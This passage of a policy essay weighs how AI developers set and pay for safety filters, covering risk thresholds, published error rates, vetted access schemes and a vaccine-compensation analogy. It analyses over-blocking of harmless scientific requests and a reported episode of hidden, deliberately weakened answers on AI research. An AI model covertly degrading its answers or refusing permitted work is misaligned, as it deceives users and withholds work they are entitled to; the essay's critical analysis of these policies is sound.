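But choosing the right ceiling is difficult. HSE's general policy treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, spread evenly over Britain's population of nearly 70 million, gives each person a risk of only about 1 in 7 million, so the model would pass easily. HSE also treats the risk of an accident that kills at least 50 people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The model would fail that test, but only if someone could show that the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 and not 1 in 100,000.

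A limit on each model's risk can also allow the total risk to grow as more models are released. If 20 models each had a separate yearly risk just under 1 in 5,000, the combined risk would be about 1 in 250.

A regulator could avoid relying on these probabilities by setting the ceiling on a capability that evaluators can test for, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known virus. But this ceiling would be crude, because it would treat a model available only to checked virologists like one available to everyone. It would also ignore benefits, so a model just above the line could be withheld despite its value for vaccine research. The developer of a model just below the line would have no reason to add even a cheap safeguard. The 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a similar disadvantage, since they removed every harmless use along with the hazard.

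### A weighted cost-benefit test

The British approach handles safeguards that sacrifice little capability much better. A developer would have to add one even when the risk was already low, but could stop when the next increase in safety meant giving up far too much capability. The test applies to each additional precaution separately, so a filter's good average results couldn't justify making it stricter if that wasted capability.

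There is also a good argument for weighting the test towards safety. According to HSE's figures, employers bear about 5% of the cost of a workplace death (£111,200 of £2,264,000). An employer concerned only with its own losses would therefore spend far too little on prevention. An AI developer would probably bear an even smaller share of the cost of an epidemic, and it knows more about its model than the regulator does. It therefore seems fairer to make the developer prove that a precaution is excessive than to make the public prove that it is necessary.

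Using the same values in different areas can also reveal poor decisions. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* argues that doing so would increase protection in some places and reduce it in others where the benefits don't justify the costs. An AI company might find, for example, that screening the contractors who can use its unfiltered models prevents more harm per pound than blocking another million biology questions. It could make that comparison without knowing *H*, provided both measures guard against similar attacks.

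However, the weighting can waste money. A contributor to *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a professional safety forum discussion, observes that £20 million spent under a factor of ten to prevent one death might do much more good elsewhere, including for people's health. Similarly, with a high factor, the law could require AI developers to block research that would save more lives than blocking it would.

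But the more basic problem is that the probability is missing. In the worked example, two honest analysts could disagree by a factor of 100 about how much a developer should give up, and a dishonest one could pick whatever probability justified the filter they wanted. A weighted test is useful for choosing between ordinary safeguards, where records of attacks and mistakes can narrow the disagreement. For rare catastrophes, its answer would look exact but mostly reflect the analyst's guess.

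### Publishing both error rates

A more modest rule would require developers to publish, for each version of a filter, the share of harmless requests it blocks and the share of dangerous requests it lets through. The regulator wouldn't have to estimate *H* or decide how much a life is worth. Anyone who disagreed with the developer's choice could apply their own estimate to these figures.

The rule would have required Anthropic to supply the missing figure for dangerous requests with its August 2026 biology change. It would also show when a company's filters block more harmless requests than a rival's without stopping more attacks.

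Developers would need to break the figures down by subject, because an average over all users would hide the effect on biologists. They would also have to estimate the base rate of dangerous requests. If one request in 100,000 had been dangerous in the earlier example, instead of one in a million, the broad filter would have blocked about 9,000 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stopped, instead of 90,000.

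Refusal rates vary so much between sets of requests that developers could make their figures look good by choosing easy tests. A regulator should have someone other than the developer choose the requests and keep some of them secret. Attackers could use detailed results to find a filter's weak spots, so the public might get only an approximate miss rate for each broad subject, while the regulator gets the full results.

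A disclosure rule wouldn't require a developer to improve its filter, even if the published figures were accurate. A company could report that its filter misses many dangerous requests, or that it blocks half of all virology questions, and keep selling the model unchanged. Customers can leave if the filter blocks too much, but the potential victims of a missed request have no such choice. Disclosure is therefore too weak to be the only rule for the most dangerous capabilities. It is still worth having alongside a ceiling or a weighted test, because a regulator needs the error rates to tell how much risk a filter removes and how much legitimate use it blocks.

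Much of what is needed to collect these figures already exists. Companies that sign the EU code generally have to give outside evaluators access to both the public model and a version with the fewest safeguards. Those evaluators could test both versions with a set of attacks and a set of ordinary professional requests. The auditors that the six US companies have promised to hire could do the same, if their contracts require them to count the harmless requests blocked as well as the attacks missed.

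## Who should bear the cost

However much useful capability a developer or regulator chooses to give up to reduce a hazard, somebody bears the loss. At present it is mostly the people whose harmless requests a filter blocks, because the developer doesn't compensate them and no AI rule requires it to count their losses. Other people could share the loss.

| Who pays | How they pay |
|---|---|
| Blocked users | Weaker answers and abandoned work |
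| All users | Higher prices, slower answers and later releases |
| The developer | Research on better filters, staff to vet applicants, lost customers |
| Taxpayers | Research grants and government reviews of applicants |
| Potential victims | Injury or death, if the hazard stays |

Decisions that look purely technical often shift the burden from one group to another. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter instead of delaying the release, which spared most users a wait but left biologists with most of the lost capability.

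Suppose a filter costs 1,000 toxicologists $5,000 each per year in lost work, or $5 million in total. Divided among ten million users, the same loss would be 50 cents each. There is a good case for sharing the loss, because $5,000 could end a small project and few people would notice 50 cents. But it also matters who pays, because if nobody feels the loss, nobody has much reason to reduce it.

### Three principles

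A common principle is that whoever creates the risk should pay. An attacker who starts an epidemic could never pay for it, so the next candidate is the developer, which makes the capability available and earns money from it.

Charging the developer only for misuse would make over-blocking worse. A developer that pays for the harm from dangerous requests, but not for the harm mistaken blocks do to its users, will block far too much, except where blocking loses it customers. It has a reason to choose the right boundary only if it pays for both.

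The principle gives no reason to charge most blocked users, because their questions only resemble dangerous ones. It applies more strongly to a laboratory trying to make a virus spread more easily, because that work is itself dangerous. Such a laboratory could reasonably pay for its own oversight.

A different principle is that whoever benefits from safety should pay for it. Everyone who could catch an engineered virus benefits from a biology filter, including people who never use AI, which suggests that taxpayers should pay. This principle supports public funding for identity checks and for scientists' access to the strongest models. The drawback is that potential victims would pay to avoid a danger that a company created for profit, and the company would have less reason to make its next model safer. Viruses also cross borders, so a country that paid for the filter would also protect many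 countries that hadn't paid.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a third answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the loss at the lowest cost, bear it. If a $10 guard on a machine would prevent $1,000 of injuries, and workers could prevent them only by working at half speed, the manufacturer should pay for the injuries, because it will then fit the guard.

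The developer is usually the cheapest cost avoider for mistaken blocks, because only the developer can see which requests its filter blocks and retrain the filter. When Anthropic retrained its filter for biology in August 2026, fallbacks fell by about 85%, a reduction biologists could not have achieved by rewording their questions.

Some losses are easier for people other than the developer to avoid. A scientist can show an identity document in a few minutes, while a developer could spend months trying to infer the same information from the scientist's questions. But leaving a loss with whoever can avoid it most easily can be unfair. A doctoral student might avoid the loss most easily by choosing a thesis unrelated to viruses, but leaving it with the student would be harsh and would eventually produce fewer virologists. Calabresi treated justice as a separate limit on what the law may do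 to reduce costs.

The principles fit together fairly well if each applies to a different part of the loss. The developer should bear the loss from mistakes it could have fixed at little expense, since that gives it a reason to fix them. Even the best available filter will still block some harmless requests, because nobody can distinguish them from dangerous ones. The public benefits from those blocks, so there is a good argument for sharing the resulting loss widely.

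### The vaccine injury programme

The United States already shares one loss of this kind. Vaccines protect the whole population but seriously injure a very small number of people. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over these injuries drove several manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a compensation programme that has accepted claims since 1988.

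A tax of 75 cents on each dose pays for the programme. A vaccine against more than one disease carries the tax once for each disease, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine costs an extra $2.25. Manufacturers pay the tax and pass it on in the price, so everyone who buys a vaccine helps pay for the programme.

A claim goes through these steps:

1. The injured person files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims, usually within three years of the first symptom. The injury must normally have lasted more than six months, unless it led to surgery in hospital or to death.
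2. Doctors at the Department of Health and Human Services review the medical records, and government lawyers respond to the claim.
3. A court official called a special master checks the injury against an official table. The table lists recognised injuries for each vaccine and how soon after the dose each must begin. If the injury fits, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause.
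4. If the injury is not in the table, the claimant has to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.
5. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It pays $250,000 for a death. It usually pays the claimant's lawyer too, even for an unsuccessful claim, if the claim was reasonable.

Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. In return, they must use the programme before they can sue the manufacturer, and the law limits what they can sue for afterwards.

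By 2025 the programme had paid more than $5 billion to roughly 12,000 people, a little over $400,000 each, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs it. It had dismissed about as many claims as it paid. Since 2006 it has compensated about one person for every million doses distributed. A million doses raise at least $750,000 in tax, which helps explain why the fund has built up a surplus of several billion dollars.

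The programme's vaccine tax follows the principle that whoever benefits from safety should pay. It does much less to encourage prevention, because the rate is the same for a vaccine that almost never injures anyone as for one that causes injuries more often. Regulators have to provide the pressure to prevent injuries instead.

### Compensating blocked researchers

A similar levy on AI would be easy to calculate if we knew how much each mistaken block cost the user. In the earlier example of ten million requests, the narrow filter blocked about 10,000 harmless ones and the broad filter about 100,000. If each block cost a user $1, a levy of a tenth of a cent per request would compensate users for the narrow filter's mistakes, and a levy of one cent would compensate them for the broad filter's.

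The levy should depend on how many harmless requests the developer blocks. A developer considering a move from the narrow filter to the broad one would then have to decide whether stopping one more dangerous request was worth paying another $90,000. Under a flat levy like the vaccine tax, the developer would pay the same for a careless filter as for a careful one.

Proving an individual loss would be much harder than in the vaccine programme. A vaccine injury can be diagnosed and dated, but a blocked scientist would have to show the value of work that never took place. That would require knowing what the full model would have answered, whether the experiment would have succeeded, and how much of the same help another model could have given. A scientist who gave up asking would also have no blocked requests to offer as evidence.

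The claimant would also have to prove that the request was harmless, which the filter couldn't determine. Payment would attract dishonest claims. People don't get injured by vaccines on purpose, but they could easily send requests designed to be blocked, and attackers could use the decisions on their claims to learn where the boundary lies.

As a partial answer, a developer could follow the vaccine programme's table and presume a loss when its filter repeatedly interrupts a verified laboratory's approved project. It could then provide a fixed remedy without asking what the project would have achieved. About 60% of the vaccine programme's awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A scheme can therefore work without perfect proof if the remedy is modest or it is hard to pose as an eligible claimant.

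Credits for using a model are the simplest remedy, and Anthropic already gives many away. Its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) reports support for hundreds of projects in biology, medicine and other sciences. In August Anthropic also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted one-year subscriptions and up to $50,000 in credits per project.

These offers don't replace what the biology filter took away. When Anthropic announced the subscriptions, it said that biologists and chemists would still be limited to its Opus models. Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026) reports that credits for studying rare diseases likewise work only on Opus or other generally available models approved for biology. More use of Opus may help a laboratory that is short of money, but it does little for one that needs an answer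 only Fable or Mythos can give. The official rules of Anthropic's credit programme also require a biosecurity assessment of each application, so a scientist whose subject looks dangerous could be denied both the stronger model and the credits.

A fast appeal would come closer to restoring the lost capability. Anthropic has a limited version for cybersecurity. Approved users who think a classifier has wrongly blocked them can send the details through a form, according to a September email to one such user (Anthropic, 2026). Staff review the block and use the feedback to improve the filter. Blocked users have the best information about the filter's mistakes, so an appeal can also help later users. To compensate blocked users, the appeal process would need a deadline, a reason for each refusal, and a route for people who haven't yet been vetted.

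The third option is for a public body to fund access by paying for the staff who check applicants and the computing that approved scientists use. This would put part of the cost on taxpayers, who benefit from the filter, and help laboratories that can pass the checks but can't afford the model.

### Identity checks instead of lost capability

Vetted access spares harmless users the permanent loss of the capability, but they have to spend time proving who they are, wait for a decision, and accept more monitoring.

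Let *b* be the weekly value of full access to a user, *v* the cost of applying, and *w* the wait in weeks. Applying is worthwhile only for a project that lasts longer than

*w* + *v*/*b*

weeks. Suppose that an application takes $1,000 of staff time and the wait is two weeks. A laboratory that gains $500 a week recovers the cost if its project lasts more than four weeks. A student who gains $50 a week would need a project longer than 22 weeks. The same form can be a minor nuisance for a drug company and a good reason for a student to give up.

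Security professionals who apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program bear some of this burden. Since October 2026 the program has had three levels: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company aims to reply within seven business days, with a decision or a request for more information. Approved users on other companies' cloud services wait about five more business days for Mythos, so the whole process could take them about 12. Applicants must also describe their security work, meet security requirements that rise with the level of access, and normally let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse.

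Progress in biology has been slower. Anthropic is working with the US government on its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved scientists access to Mythos models. By August it had enrolled its first participants, but it did not say how many. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Anthropic expected to open enrolment "soon". By then, the biology block had been in place for 12 weeks and most scientists still could not apply.

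OpenAI has several access routes for life scientists. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, and acknowledges that the company's ordinary safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". A separate programme gives vetted organisations access to the company's main models for biology. The most capable option is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models made for life-science research. OpenAI opened it to qualified business customers in the United States in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

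GPT-Rosalind has two levels, Discovery and Research. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading papers, analysing data and planning experiments, and is monitored more strictly than Research. The newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is available only to "a limited set" of organisations with Research approval, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. An organisation has to verify itself, describe its research and pass a review. Its owner or administrator then has to accept the terms and activate the model before the organisation gives each user permission.

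OpenAI also asks some users to accept part of the cost of misuse. The terms in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require an approved organisation to cover third-party claims against OpenAI if anyone uses the organisation's access in breach of the terms. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt. The organisation must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours and name someone to watch for threats from its own staff.

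Calabresi's principle supports this clause for ordinary misuse, because a laboratory knows its staff and can withdraw a password much more easily than OpenAI can find out who is using it. For an epidemic, the promise is nearly worthless, because the damage would exceed anything a laboratory owns and the victims would bear the rest. The clause also requires an honest laboratory to accept liability with no stated limit, and a cautious university lawyer might well refuse to sign it.

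### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) tries to match the checks to the danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published the framework, which covers models trained on biological data rather than general chatbots. It has four levels of risk, and the checks depend on whether a user downloads the whole model or reaches it through the developer's server.

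| Risk level | To download the model | To use it on a server |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | No checks | No checks |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate user | No checks |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate user |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules belongs at level 1. A model that designs gene-therapy viruses to escape existing immunity belongs at level 3 if it is unlikely to work for other viruses. Models trained on the genomes of dangerous germs and checked against new laboratory data are included in level 4.

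For level 2, a developer might check the user's email address and institution. At the next level, it might also check an identity document and publications or conference records. At the highest level, it would check the project's funding or speak to a colleague who knows about the project. Carter and Butchello based these checks partly on those of companies that make DNA to order, which already have to decide who may buy sequences from dangerous germs.

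The table shows how a developer can reduce the burden on users by taking on more of it itself. If it keeps the model on its own server, it can watch for unusual use and maintain the safeguards, so each user needs to prove less. Users also don't need powerful computers or the skill to run the model. But paying for the server and monitoring is difficult for a small university group. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable procedures, which would move some of the cost to public and charitable budgets.

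### Who is left out

Access programmes favour people who belong to large, familiar institutions. The framework's interviewees worried about this, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy are often biased against newer, poorer and less conventional organisations, particularly in the Global South. They suggest flexible criteria, including accepting a reasonable explanation when a user has no publications. One interviewee wanted a person to make these judgements instead of an automated check. Human review would let in more honest outsiders, but it would cost more, and a persuasive attacker could deceive the reviewer.

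| Programme | Who can apply | Who is left out or disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Organisations, and individuals for Defense Access | Independent testers who need Red Team Access |
| Anthropic, biology | General enrolment had not opened by 1 September 2026 | Most life scientists until it opens |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations, and laboratories at US universities | Independent researchers, and foreign laboratories whose institutions have no suitable agreement |
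| OpenAI, main models for biology | Vetted organisations | Individuals, and small laboratories without the required controls |

The cybersecurity programme excludes some of the people who most need it. Someone who tests companies' defences alone can get only Defense Access, because the next level is for organisations. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model on a customer's systems, and one that wants to build the model into a product can only register its interest. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces, and considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over access.

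There are reasons for these exclusions. A lone applicant has no employer to supervise the work or confirm the applicant's account, and a product can pass the capability on to strangers. But the exclusions leave an independent tester with the same loss as before vetted access began. The tester may be worse off than before if competing firms now have a better model.

Small laboratories face a similar problem in biology. For the GPT-Rosalind preview, OpenAI's *Request access* required a compliance process, controls against misuse by staff, strong security and a designated person responsible for safety. The person applying also had to pass a government identity check. A drug company already has all of this. In a five-person group, the head of the laboratory would have to do most of it on top of the research.

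Students usually depend on someone senior to apply for access. Anthropic requires the head of a laboratory to apply for its discounted subscriptions, and OpenAI requires the head or a designated lead to apply for its GPT-Rosalind academic plan. OpenAI's general offer for academics, described in *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, requires the applicant to be a faculty member or postdoctoral researcher who has published in the past three years. A student can sometimes join an approved group, but an independent scientist with no group has nobody to sponsor an application.

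Foreign researchers face extra barriers. Only laboratories at US universities can use the GPT-Rosalind academic plan, so other laboratories need an agreement through their institution. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access with the US government. It says it is trying to make more organisations abroad eligible, and it has already admitted some. MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were to get Mythos Preview. That is a useful start for protecting important software, but far more organisations have software to defend.

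Demand for subsidised access is large even when the model has its ordinary safeguards. The University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a letter to staff, says that OpenAI put new applicants on a waiting list in August while it reviewed more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 places. Reviews would take much longer if each application also needed biological vetting. If developers don't pay for enough reviewers, scientists will have to wait longer for access.

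### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

All these programmes depend on users knowing that a filter has blocked them. For about a day in June 2026, Anthropic used a restriction that it deliberately hid from the people it affected.

Anthropic had a policy of weakening Claude Fable 5's answers about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the company's estimate that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic defended the limits as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its rules.

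*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. An attacker who sees a notice knows the attempt has failed and can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. To withstand this, a developer has to block a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. Without a notice, the attacker doesn't know which attempts failed, so the developer needs only a smaller safety margin.

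Hiding a filter from users makes each mistake more costly. Suppose a visible filter wrongly affects 400 harmless requests in every million and a hidden one affects 100. With the visible filter, a user gets a labelled answer from a weaker model and loses $1. With the hidden one, the user relies on a deliberately poor answer and loses $20. For every million requests, the visible filter causes $400 in losses and the hidden one $2,000, even though the visible filter makes four times as many mistakes. On these invented figures, hiding the filter would reduce the total loss only if the visible version made more than 20 times as many mistakes as the hidden one.

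A hidden filter also prevents users from reporting its errors. A researcher who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the filter caused it, the model made an ordinary mistake or the task was beyond the model's ability. This makes it hard for outsiders to check Anthropic's claim that the filter has very few false positives, and hard for Anthropic to correct that claim if it is wrong. Even people whose requests the filter never affected would have reason to distrust the model's answers about AI.

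The limits on Fable 5 would probably have harmed ordinary users more than the people Anthropic most wanted to stop. A well-funded rival that had read about the limits could compare Fable 5's answers with another model's and notice where Fable 5's were worse. An individual researcher would have less time and money to do that.

Like other averages over all traffic, the 0.03% figure is a poor measure of the effect on people who work on AI every day, and they reacted harshly. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it appalling to lose access for his work in such an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee who co-led its effort to build an AI scientist, argued that the limits would hold back medical research that depends on AI, including work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He was describing a possible effect, and there is no public measurement of how often the limits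 affected such research.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch, apologising and saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It would now visibly send requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8, as it did with requests about biology and cybersecurity, and would give developers connecting directly a reason for the refusal. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which fits its original argument that hidden filters can be narrower.

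The episode is good evidence for disclosure. Outsiders found the policy through one paragraph in the system card and got it changed within a day. If Anthropic had left that paragraph out, users might have kept receiving weakened answers for months. But AI researchers are unusually likely to read system cards, and many have large audiences. A hidden limit on toxicology might have attracted much less attention, so developers shouldn't rely on public anger to find their mistakes.

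The reversal also left the restriction in place. Users now learn when Anthropic has withheld its best answer, but the company still decides whether to withhold it. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category of refusals.

### When the company gains from a restriction

That decision is more troubling for AI research than for weapons, because the people Anthropic restricts include its competitors. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while weakening the model for others who tried to do the same. He thought this would still advance the technology and increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate danger to justify monopolies.

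Anthropic may sincerely believe that spreading this capability would be dangerous. A restriction can reduce a real hazard and also help the company that imposes it. But the company may unconsciously include the harm to its own business in its estimate of *H* and leave the value of a rival's work out of its estimate of *B*. Since both errors favour blocking, outsiders have good reason to want more evidence for this restriction than for one on nerve agents, where Anthropic has no commercial interest.

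Biology may be moving in the same direction. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, reports that the company has opened a laboratory in the San Francisco area and in June began a programme to develop drugs for neglected diseases. Anthropic says it isn't competing with drug companies, and Deutscher suggests it may plan to license its discoveries to them. Even so, its scientists can use capabilities that most outside biologists can't. Whether or not Anthropic wants this advantage, it grows with every month of delay in vetting those biologists.

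Commercial pressure can also make a company block too little. Blocked customers leave, and large customers can complain to a sales manager. A developer that follows its own interests might therefore be lenient towards drug companies with big contracts and strict towards students. The main way to get access to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is through a business agreement, which helps control who can use the model but also ties a safety decision to a sale.

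Moving some of these decisions outside the company would help. A developer could still run its filters day to day, since it knows most about attacks and can respond fastest. An outside panel could hear appeals from people refused access and decide whether to approve any new restriction on work that competes with the developer's own. The panel would need to know the filter's error rates and which of the developer's staff are exempt. Developers could fund the panel by paying a levy for each harmless request their filters block.

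A government could run the panel, but governments have interests too. The US government helps decide who gets Anthropic's most sensitive cybersecurity access, and it might favour American organisations over equally careful foreign ones. In June it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without publishing its evidence. An official panel would deserve more trust than a company only if it explained its decisions and let the people disadvantaged by them respond.
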